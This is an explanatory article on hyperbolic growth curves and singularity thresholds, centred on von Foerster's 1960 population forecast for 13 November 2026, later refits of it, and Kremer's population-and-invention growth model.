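# Hyperbolic growth and accelerating trends as arguments for a technological singularity

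## Hyperbolic growth and the meanings of a singularity threshold

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technology changes so fast, or becomes so much more capable than people, that human affairs stop following any familiar pattern. Some arguments for expecting one start from historical data. A forecaster picks a quantity, such as world population, economic output, computing power or the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, observes that its growth has accelerated, fits a curve to the record and extends the curve to a date. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

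A singularity forecast depends on both the curve and the singularity threshold, which is the condition the forecaster says marks the singularity. Some curves become infinite at a finite date, and that point can serve as the threshold. Others stay finite at every date, so the forecaster has to base the threshold on something other than the curve.

### Origin of the term

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in his obituary of a colleague, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. This single sentence in a long obituary gives no quantity,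 equation or date, and does not specify which of the two men chose the word. In a letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a mechanism for a singularity without using that word. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

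In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind when using the word. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily for decades.

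The term has since acquired more meanings. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature and identified three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Many writers, including Vinge, mix several of these meanings. Only one requires anything to become infinite, and Sandberg found few if any people who thought it plausible. Critics have nonetheless assumed from the word "singularity" that a technological singularity must be a mathematical one, and have dismissed it as unphysical.

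### Constant, exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity under constant growth gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives the example of a virus whose carriers double every week, a growth rate of 100% a week however many carriers there are. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the rate rises as a power of the quantity's size, and it reaches infinity at a finite date.

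The three quantities below all start at 100 and all grow at 1% a year to begin with.

| Year | Constant growth | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth | Growth rate of the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 150 | 165 | 200 | 2% |
| 75 | 175 | 212 | 400 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 188 | 240 | 800 | 8% |
| 99 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 272 | infinite | infinite |

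The exponential is finite at year 1,000, at about 2.2 million. But at year 25 the exponential is at 128 and the hyperbola at 133, a 4% gap that ordinary errors in historical data could easily hide.

### The growth equation and the time left

One equation covers all three columns:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the size of the quantity, a is a positive constant and b is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^b. With b = 0 the rate is fixed at a, which is exponential growth. With b above 0 the rate climbs as x climbs, which is hyperbolic growth. (Constant growth is the case b = −1.) For b above 0, integrating from a starting size x₀ at time zero gives

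x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − a·b·t, or x(t) = [x₀^(−b) − a·b·t]^(−1/b)

The quantity in square brackets shrinks steadily and hits zero at a definite time. Since x is that quantity raised to a negative power, x becomes infinite at the same moment. This is a finite-time singularity, and its calendar date is the singularity date, t_s. Setting the bracket to zero gives t_s = 1/(b·a·x₀^b). The term a·x₀^b is just the growth rate at the start, and any moment can serve as the start, so

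time left = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) derives the same date for the case a = 1. In the table, where b = 1, a rate of 1% at year 0 puts the singularity 100 years away, and a rate of 2% at year 50 puts it 50 years away, so both give year 100.

Under the formula, the time left before the singularity depends heavily on b. A quantity growing at 3% a year has 33 years left if b = 1, 67 years if b = 0.5 and 333 years if b = 0.1. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, correctly stress that any positive exponent, however small, produces a singularity, but a small enough exponent puts the date too far away to have practical importance.

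For b = 1, the time left is inversely proportional to x, so each doubling of x uses up half of the remaining time. The Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* gives a toy example that starts with 100 million people in the year 1 and a first doubling that takes 1,000 years. The next doublings take 500, 250 and 125 years, which brings the population to 1.6 billion in 1875. Infinitely many more doublings follow before the year 2000, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. For other values of b, each doubling uses up a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) of the remaining time, about 29% for b = 0.5, and the total time is still finite.

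However, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Sandberg works through two similar cases. If x grows at the rate x·(1 + log x), the solution is exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If the rate is instead x·(1 + (log x)²), the solution is exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. It is hard to imagine a historical dataset good enough to tell the two apart. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, the inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured the finite case. He argued that the value of a network of n users grows roughly as n·log n, and tentatively ruled out anything faster because he thought infinite information was unlikely.

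### Plotting the inverse

For b = 1, the solution simplifies to 1/x = a·(t_s − t), so 1/x falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date, t_s. In the table, 1/x falls from 0.01 at year 0 to 0.005 at year 50 and 0.0025 at year 75, and reaches zero at year 100. Under exponential growth, 1/x falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko recommends this plot as a practical test. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), he notes that physicists routinely use it near phase transitions, but he knew of no demographic paper that did. The plot makes a departure from the hyperbola easy to see. On ordinary axes, any fast-growing curve shoots upward, so a slight slowdown near the top is hard to spot. On the inverse plot, the points visibly depart from a line headed for zero, as those for world population do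 after 2000.

The plot tests only b = 1. For any other exponent, the forecaster must plot x^(−b) to get a straight line, and so must know b beforehand. Johansen and Sornette instead plotted the logarithm of the data against the logarithm of the time remaining until t_s, so that the slope gives the exponent. This requires choosing t_s beforehand. They resorted to this method because direct fits to sparse and noisy data produced many solutions that fit almost equally well.

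### Why an exponential has no date of its own

An exponential drawn on ordinary axes seems to turn vertical near its right-hand end. If the plot is extended by ten years, that steep part looks flatter and a new steep part appears at the new end. Kevin Kelly (2006), in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves along with the observer, and he reposted the essay twenty years later with the same conclusion. Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, objected to the word "singularity" on similar grounds, because no point on an exponential differs much from any other.

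In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential curve has no special point, but he defended his forecast. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the same doublings, starting from 10 million, transformed ordinary life. The defence is sound as far as it goes, but it defines the threshold by the consequences of growth, and the curve doesn't show which level is transformative. Somebody has to decide that, and Kurzweil's own threshold relies on comparing computing power with human brains.

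In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) measures AI by processor performance, doubling every 18 months, and supposes that human intelligence is 100 times ahead. AI then reaches the human level in about ten years. Each further factor of ten in the assumed gap adds just under five years. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, which at that pace means a difference of some 57 years in when AI reaches the human level.

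After the crossover, Kendiukhov assumes that machines do the engineering, with b = 1. Processor performance is growing at a continuous rate of about 46% a year, so by the time-left formula it reaches infinity only 2.16 years later. A hyperbola reaches high thresholds close together in time. The one in the table takes nine years to go from 1,000 to 10,000, and less than one year to go from 10,000 to 100,000. For a forecaster who trusts a hyperbola, the choice of high threshold therefore matters little, which is a large part of the hyperbola's appeal.

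If exponential growth is mistaken for hyperbolic growth, the predicted date of the singularity keeps receding. For a quantity growing at a steady 2% a year, the time-left formula with b = 1 puts the singularity 50 years away, and a decade later it still puts it 50 years away.

### What survives a change of units

Whether a trend accelerates depends partly on the units. Sandberg describes a model of "linear takeover" in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line. People notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so they perceive the exponential of that line. Machines seem to stagnate for a long time and then suddenly overtake them, even though the machines have improved at a constant rate. Conversely, an exponential trend becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Intelligence has no natural unit, so saying that it is growing exponentially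 means little until someone fixes the scale.

An infinite value at a finite date is more robust, because it survives any rescaling that preserves the order of sizes and has no upper limit. As x passes every finite level on the way to t_s, the rescaled quantity does too, so it becomes infinite at the same date. For example, in one of Moravec's models, which Sandberg reviews, computer power is the exponential of accumulated knowledge, and the computers produce the knowledge. Computer power then follows the hyperbola −1/t, with t rising to zero from below, while knowledge follows log(−1/t). Knowledge grows far more slowly, but both become infinite at t = 0. On a scale with an upper limit of 100, by contrast, a hyperbola would only rise to 100.

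A singularity in calendar time can disappear when time is measured differently. If machines double their speed every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four calendar years. Measured in the machines' working time, the same growth is exponential and has no singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and compares what participants and outside observers might experience.

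### Thresholds in use

The threshold closest to Good's and Vinge's is machine intelligence above the human level, which Kendiukhov calls the weak singularity. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* describes a more demanding version, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The weak singularity does not require accelerating growth, because linear growth will also cross the human level eventually, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. Evidence of acceleration is therefore relevant to when machines pass that level, and only if the measured quantity is comparable between machines and people.

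Other authors place the threshold where prediction fails. Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", and described science fiction writers who felt an opaque wall across the future. Kurzweil compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, but considers it difficult rather than impossible to see past. This threshold also does not require growth. Sandberg cites a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand adjust to each other step by step. With some settings, prices become chaotic and small uncertainties multiply, so forecasts fail beyond a certain range without any long-run growth.

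Economists tend to look at growth rates, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy that has automated all production of goods while technology keeps improving. Ignoring depreciation, output then grows at the rate g + s·A, where g is the rate of technical progress, s is the share of output invested and A is the level of technology. Because A grows exponentially, the growth rate eventually does too. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* places both explosions at the top of a range of possible effects of AI. The range begins with slower growth and includes a permanent increase in the growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought.

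A fixed growth rate is a more convenient threshold for testing against data. The economist William Nordhaus used one, and writers on explosive growth, meaning growth of world output far above anything on record, often set the threshold at 30% a year. If growth is hyperbolic, this gives nearly the same date as a threshold of infinity. By the time-left formula with b = 1, growth passes 30% a year about three years and four months before t_s. Exponential growth at 3% a year never reaches the threshold.

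Authors are hard to sort by type. Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting Type II and Kurzweil as predicting Type I. But Sandberg points out that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model, and that whether improvement that shortens its own doubling time reaches infinity depends on the exact function. Some models are hybrids, such as Johansen and Sornette's equation, whose solution reaches a finite value at the critical time while its growth rate becomes infinite.

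An infinite value is the strictest threshold, and Kendiukhov prefers it for that reason. If machine intelligence became infinite, it would pass every other threshold anyone might propose, so nobody would have to agree on how to measure human intelligence. But no physical quantity can become infinite. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose argument Sandberg reviews, held that a plausible law of knowledge growth must not give infinite knowledge in finite time, which excludes b above 0, and must not have knowledge starting from nothing at a finite date in the past, which excludes b below 0. These conditions leave only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a growth law doesn't need to hold for all time. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take these as marking where a theory stops applying. Sandberg thinks a growth model should be judged by how well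 it fits the past and present.

That reply leads to the last threshold, a change of regime. Johansen and Sornette regard singularities as idealisations that never occur in nature but indicate an approaching abrupt transition, like the critical point of a phase change. Sandberg lists several related ideas, including a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and the midpoint of an S-curve (a curve that starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling), where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow. Interpreting the singularity as a change of regime keeps hyperbolic fits from implying something absurd, but makes them harder to test. Population growth peaked around 1970, some eighty years before the date Johansen and Sornette calculated. They took the early slowdown as a sign that the transition had already begun, but someone who thought the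 hyperbola was the wrong curve would also have expected a slowdown.

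## World population and the predicted date of 13 November 2026

### The equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, made the prediction of 13 November 2026 in *Doomsday* (1960). The paper starts from the standard model of an animal population, in which crowding slows growth and produces an S-curve. Fruit flies in milk bottles follow this model reasonably well, but the authors suspected that people would not, because people communicate and can form coalitions. In game-theory terms, they treated humanity as a single player with nature as its opponent, and supposed that a larger coalition might play better. The growth rate would then rise with the population.

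To test this, they gathered 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, from encyclopaedias, almanacs and the statistics of the League of Nations and the United Nations (UN). They threw out any that looked like copies of another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. In the terms of the general growth equation, b is 1/0.990, or about 1.01, so the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to population. The authors had tentatively assumed a weaker link.

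The growth rate on this curve is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which comes to 1.5% in 1960. Each doubling takes a fixed share of the remaining time. The paper gives that share as 0.445, but its own formula with an exponent of 0.990 gives 0.50. The difference is small. A doubling that began in 1960 would take 34 years instead of 30.

Von Foerster and colleagues considered it safe to extend the curve because they went only 4% beyond their last observation. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The 4% refers to calendar time, but the extrapolation is much larger when measured in population doublings. On the fitted curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958. It would then have to double more than three times by 2020, and infinitely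 many times in the seven years after that.

### The joke and the serious argument

The fit put the singularity date at 2026.87, which is the middle of November, with an error of 5.5 years either way. According to a news report from *Science* that appears in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the centre of that range for a suitable day and found a Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday. In an interview with Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the day a joke that the science did not support. The fit supported only a range from 2021 to 2032. That range covers only the uncertainty in the constants and assumes that the law of growth would hold to the end.

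Other parts of the article were playful. Von Foerster and his co-authors ran the curve backwards to find the date of a hypothetical Adam, when the population N equals 1, and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They also wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Newspapers around the world covered the story, as MacEachern (2026) describes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person to warn of extinction, but one who used "earnest and scholarly equations".

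The serious argument was about population control. Pessimists of the time expected food and other resources to run out. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, through several technological revolutions, and that this was why nothing external would stop the growth. People would have to stop it themselves, with a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", that would hold births level with deaths. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the whole article as a tongue-in-cheek case for such self-regulation, by an author who did not expect any doomsday in 2026.

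Cohen complained that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation indeed has no term for that choice, but the complaint is unfair to the article, which ends by recommending that people have fewer children.

### Demographers' objections

Demographers mostly disliked the paper. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, Ansley Coale wrote in a 1961 letter to *Science* that most demographers had taken it for a joke, and insisted that the theory could not survive scrutiny. Others pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

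The nine-month objection rules out an infinite population but does not affect most of the forecast, because the curve's doubling time falls to nine months only in the spring of 2025, when the equation gives about 120 billion people. Anyone who doubted the figure for 2000 or 2020 needed a different argument, about births and deaths, and this was the main disagreement. Demographers project population from fertility and mortality in each age group, and they saw no reason for fertility to keep rising with the size of the population. Von Foerster and his co-authors used only the total population. They thought demographers had left out people's ability to communicate, and so to enlarge the available resources.

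The authors answered their critics in *Science* more than once. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a note of April 1962 titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a statement of what follows if certain assumptions hold, and "forecast" for a statement of what will happen. The subtitle of the 1960 article was conditional in the same way, since it said that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The authors also wrote in the article that a reader who rejected the theory of coalitions could still accept the equation as an empirical summary of the record. That is a fair defence of the fit, but the theory was the only reason they had given for expecting the trend to continue.

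### From 1960 to the predicted date

Dorn's prediction did badly. For about three decades the equation's population figures were, if anything, too low. The table compares them with rounded mid-year estimates from the UN and World Bank.

| Year | Population from the 1960 equation (billions) | Growth rate the equation requires | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
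| 1975 | 3.6 | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 5.6 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.0% | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 29% | 8.1 |

Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ slightly on when population fell behind the prediction. The historian Alan MacEachern says in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that it began to fall behind around 1993, halfway to the predicted date. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still ahead at the halfway point, which he puts in 1994. The predicted and recorded populations were so close in those years that a small revision to the estimates could change which account is right.

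The departure from the equation was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The rate peaked between the early 1960s and about 1970, depending on the estimates, at a little over 2% a year. That was faster than the equation required at the time, so population ran ahead of the curve. But the equation required the rate to keep rising, past 2% in 1977 and to 3% by 1993, when actual growth was only about half that. Because of its earlier lead, the total stayed near the curve for some fifteen years after the growth rate had turned away from it, and in 1987 the total alone still appeared to fit the law.

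The UN's 2024 projections put the world population at about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is close to the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had called for. This drop happened without a peoplo-stat. The population is still growing, partly because so many people are of childbearing age.

The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the *Science* report, calls the equation's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". His view assumes that the centuries of hyperbolic growth were exceptional, whereas the 1960 authors believed they had found a law covering two thousand years.

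### Yakovenko's four stages

Yakovenko revisited the question using longer and better population data, with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He concluded that the hyperbola fits the data only from about 1700 to 2000, and he divided the record into four stages.

From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, world population grew almost exponentially from about 4.5 million, taking some 2,800 years to increase by a factor of e, or about 2.7. (The preprint's abstract gives 2,080 years, which looks like a slip because the other constants in the text are consistent only with 2,800.) At that pace, the world would have about 200 million people today.

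After 3000 BCE, the estimates rise above the exponential. Yakovenko describes both this stage and the one before it with a single equation,

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

in which T is the 2,800 years and C is a second constant. Dividing by N gives a growth rate of 1/T + N/C, a fixed part plus a part proportional to population. While population is small, the fixed part dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As population rises, the second part takes over and growth becomes nearly hyperbolic. The two parts were equal at 0.39 billion people, which the fitted curve reaches in 1191. This curve also has a singularity date, in the year 3130.

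Yakovenko derives the equation from a feedback between population and what he calls fitness, meaning accumulated knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Population grows at a rate proportional to fitness, and fitness grows at a rate proportional to population. The difference between the two growth rates is therefore constant, and it gives the term 1/T in the equation. This idea is similar to the coalition argument of 1960.

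The third stage begins around 1700, when the data turn sharply upward. The same equation fits, but with a T of 593 years and a C about a quarter as large, so a population of a given size grows roughly four times as fast. The curve soon becomes almost a pure hyperbola, with a singularity date of 2030. If the earlier curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

The longer population record undermines the claim in the 1960 subtitle. It contains two near-hyperbolas, whose singularity dates are eleven centuries apart. For the year 1, von Foerster's equation gives 95 million people, and Yakovenko's earlier curve gives 190 million. Someone who fitted the data perfectly in 1690 would have calculated a date around 3130, and could not have known that a period of faster growth was about to begin.

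Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the mass burning of fossil fuels. His evidence is that between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. Before 1700 the two were unrelated. But the linear relationship would appear whether fuel allowed more people to live or more people burned more fuel, and Yakovenko's own model includes both effects. The timing also fits his explanation poorly, because his two curves cross in 1693, some eighty years before James Watt's steam engine.

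### Turning the infinity into a peak

In the fourth stage, after 2000, population falls away from the hyperbola, so the data on the inverse plot bend upward from the straight line. Yakovenko describes the bend with a formula from quantum physics, where two energy levels that seem about to cross can instead curve away from each other. Physicists call this an avoided crossing. In its simpler form the formula is

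1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²) / C

where t_s is 2030, C is 2.63 × 10^11 and τ is 32 years. Without τ this would be the plain hyperbola. With it, the time left and τ act as the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the long side takes the place of the time left. Three hundred years before 2030, the long side is 301.7 years, so τ makes almost no difference. In 2030 itself the long side is 32 years instead of zero, and population is C/32, or about 8.2 billion. Yakovenko's full version, which also allows for the fixed part of the growth rate, gives a maximum of 8.23 billion.

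After 2030 the long side lengthens again, so the predicted population falls as fast as it rose. The formula gives 5.82 billion people for 2062, the same as for 1998. The symmetry comes from the mathematics, since the formula contains no births, deaths or ages.

The choice of formula also helps determine the singularity date. A curve of this shape always lies above the straight line on the inverse plot, so the line must pass slightly below the data, which moves the date forward to 2030. Yakovenko found that with dates of 2040 or 2050, which Johansen and Sornette had also tried, no value of τ could fit the data after 2000. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had rounded off the hyperbola differently, so that the yearly increase in population peaks at the singularity date and the total then levels off without falling. He first put that date at 2007 and later at 2000. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve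 because the yearly increase peaked long before 2030, the singularity date given by the straight line.

Yakovenko's own formula also does poorly when checked against growth rates. It puts the peak at about 1.6% a year in 1998, but the actual peak was higher and came some three decades earlier. Yakovenko explains the cutoff by arguing that a society cannot keep accelerating once its growth time, the time it takes to grow by a factor of e, falls to about a human lifespan. His fit gives a minimum growth time of 64 years, but the world population was growing at about 2% a year in the 1960s, which corresponds to a growth time of about 50 years. The formula follows total population closely enough to look convincing on a graph, although its figure for 1960 is about 7% too high.

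The predicted peak also looks too low. Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank data that ended at 8.062 billion in mid-2023, and the curve's maximum was only 168 million higher. World population has been growing by about 70 million a year, enough to pass that maximum by the end of 2025. The UN's 2024 projections, which run slightly higher than the World Bank's series, put the total at about 8.3 billion in mid-2026. That is about 1% above the predicted maximum, which is within the error of such a rough fit. The error in the growth rate is harder to explain this way, because the formula predicts that growth will have slowed to a third of a percent a year by 2026, less than half the actual rate.

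The UN's central projection has world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its expected peak closer to the present, and that his own date is roughly compatible with its low scenarios. He adds that a delay of a decade or two would be minuscule on the scale of human history. That is reasonable if he is claiming only that hyperbolic growth has ended, which is clear from the data after 2000 without any formula. It does not support 2030 as the date of the peak, because his formula cannot fit the recent data if its singularity date is moved even ten years later.

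## Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and his co-authors found an equation that fitted the population record, but they had only a loose idea about coalitions to explain it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived almost the same equation from two assumptions, one about food and one about inventions. An extended version of his model also explains why the acceleration ended.

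### Kremer's derivation

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers crowd the same land, so each adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Above some income ȳ the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. If this adjustment is quick, income stays at ȳ and population settles at

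p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Here 1 − α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of it. If that share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people without making anyone richer.

The second assumption is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. An invention takes the same work to make whether a village or a continent uses it, so twice as many people produce twice as many useful inventions. Kremer writes the growth rate of technology as g·p, where g is research productivity per person and p is population.

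Because population is a power of technology, its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times technology's:

population growth rate = g·p / (1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. Without the second assumption, technology would improve at a rate unrelated to population. If that rate were constant, population would grow exponentially.

The argument applies to any area whose people share ideas, which in the long run has usually meant most of the world. It does not imply that more populous countries should be richer. In Kremer's example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can use inventions from everywhere.

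### The test on a million years of data

Kremer compared population with its subsequent growth rate over 37 periods, starting with *Homo erectus* a million years ago. Growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. In his basic regression, each additional billion people goes with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the growth exponent from the data, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960.

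Much of this close fit comes from the modern data, where growth rates vary most. Starting from Kremer's figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, a hyperbola with his coefficient gives about 5 million in the year 1, but his own table lists 170 million. Growth in antiquity was far faster than the modern relationship implies. Kremer found signs of a break around 200 BC, which he thought might reflect the settlement of new land, or chance. When he reweighted the data to give long periods more influence, population still predicted growth at every date after 4000 BC. The evidence that growth accelerated is much stronger than the evidence that it followed one constant law.

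### Regions cut off by rising seas

A correlation over time can't show that population caused the acceleration, since many other things also changed. Kremer therefore looked for separate populations of different sizes. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors, so their technology should have advanced faster.

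The last column of the table gives the density that Kremer's simple equation implies for 1500 if its one free constant is set to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
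| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and polished stone tools, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

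Those odds hold only if every other cause is unrelated to a landmass's size. But larger landmasses also tend to have more species to domesticate and more varied climates, which could produce the same ranking. The comparison is still hard to reconcile with any theory in which technology advances at the same pace everywhere regardless of population.

The model predicts the regions' population densities much less accurately than their ranking. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their recorded density. It also reaches the Old World's density only with a constant over six times the one from the regression, which implies that the Old World was growing at 1.4% a year in 1500. Its population would then have become infinite in the 1570s, according to the time-left formula. Kremer acknowledged that the calibration required "heroic assumptions" and suggested that a low estimate of the starting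 population might explain part of the mismatch.

### The general equation for producing ideas

Kremer's assumption about inventions is a special case of an equation that the economist Charles Jones had proposed:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, and dA/dt is the yearly addition to it. L is the number of people looking for ideas, which is everyone in Kremer's model and only researchers in most modern ones. The constant δ converts their effort into ideas.

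The exponent λ describes how researchers affect each other. With λ = 1, doubling their number doubles the flow of ideas. Duplicated work pushes λ below 1, while specialisation and contact between inventors can push it above 1. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. They help if φ is positive, but if it is negative, each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made. Kremer's simple model has λ = 1 and φ = 1.

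Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). Whether growth is hyperbolic then depends on what happens to L.

| Number of people seeking ideas | Result when φ is below 1 | Condition for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Growth slows | φ > 1 |
| Grows at a steady rate n | Growth settles at λn/(1−φ) | φ > 1 |
| Grows as far as food allows | Can still accelerate | λ > (1−α)(1−φ) |

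The last row shows Kremer's model, where the growth exponent for population is b = λ − (1−α)(1−φ). Suppose φ = 0, so that each person adds the same absolute amount to technology however much already exists. With λ = 1 and a land share of one third, b is still two thirds. Keeping λ and the land share at those values, growth is hyperbolic for any φ above −2, because better technology keeps increasing the number of inventors. If the number of inventors stops responding to technology, hyperbolic growth requires φ > 1, a much harder condition to meet.

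Kremer thought the modern record ruled out a φ above 1, because growth would then speed up by larger and larger steps. Growth of income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, so it should have passed 3.5% during the twentieth, but it did not.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how much growth each researcher produces by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity by the effective number of researchers working on it. Maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research effort across the US economy rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while productivity growth fell somewhat. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving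 about every 13 years.

These results imply a low φ. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) summarises them with a parameter equal to 1 − φ, which is about 3 if λ = 1 and about 2 if λ = 3/4, so φ is about −2 or −1 respectively. Kremer's attempt to combine modern and historical growth had given φ = 0.4. The estimates differ mainly because he used population growth of 1% a year as the growth of inventive effort, whereas the number of researchers has grown much faster.

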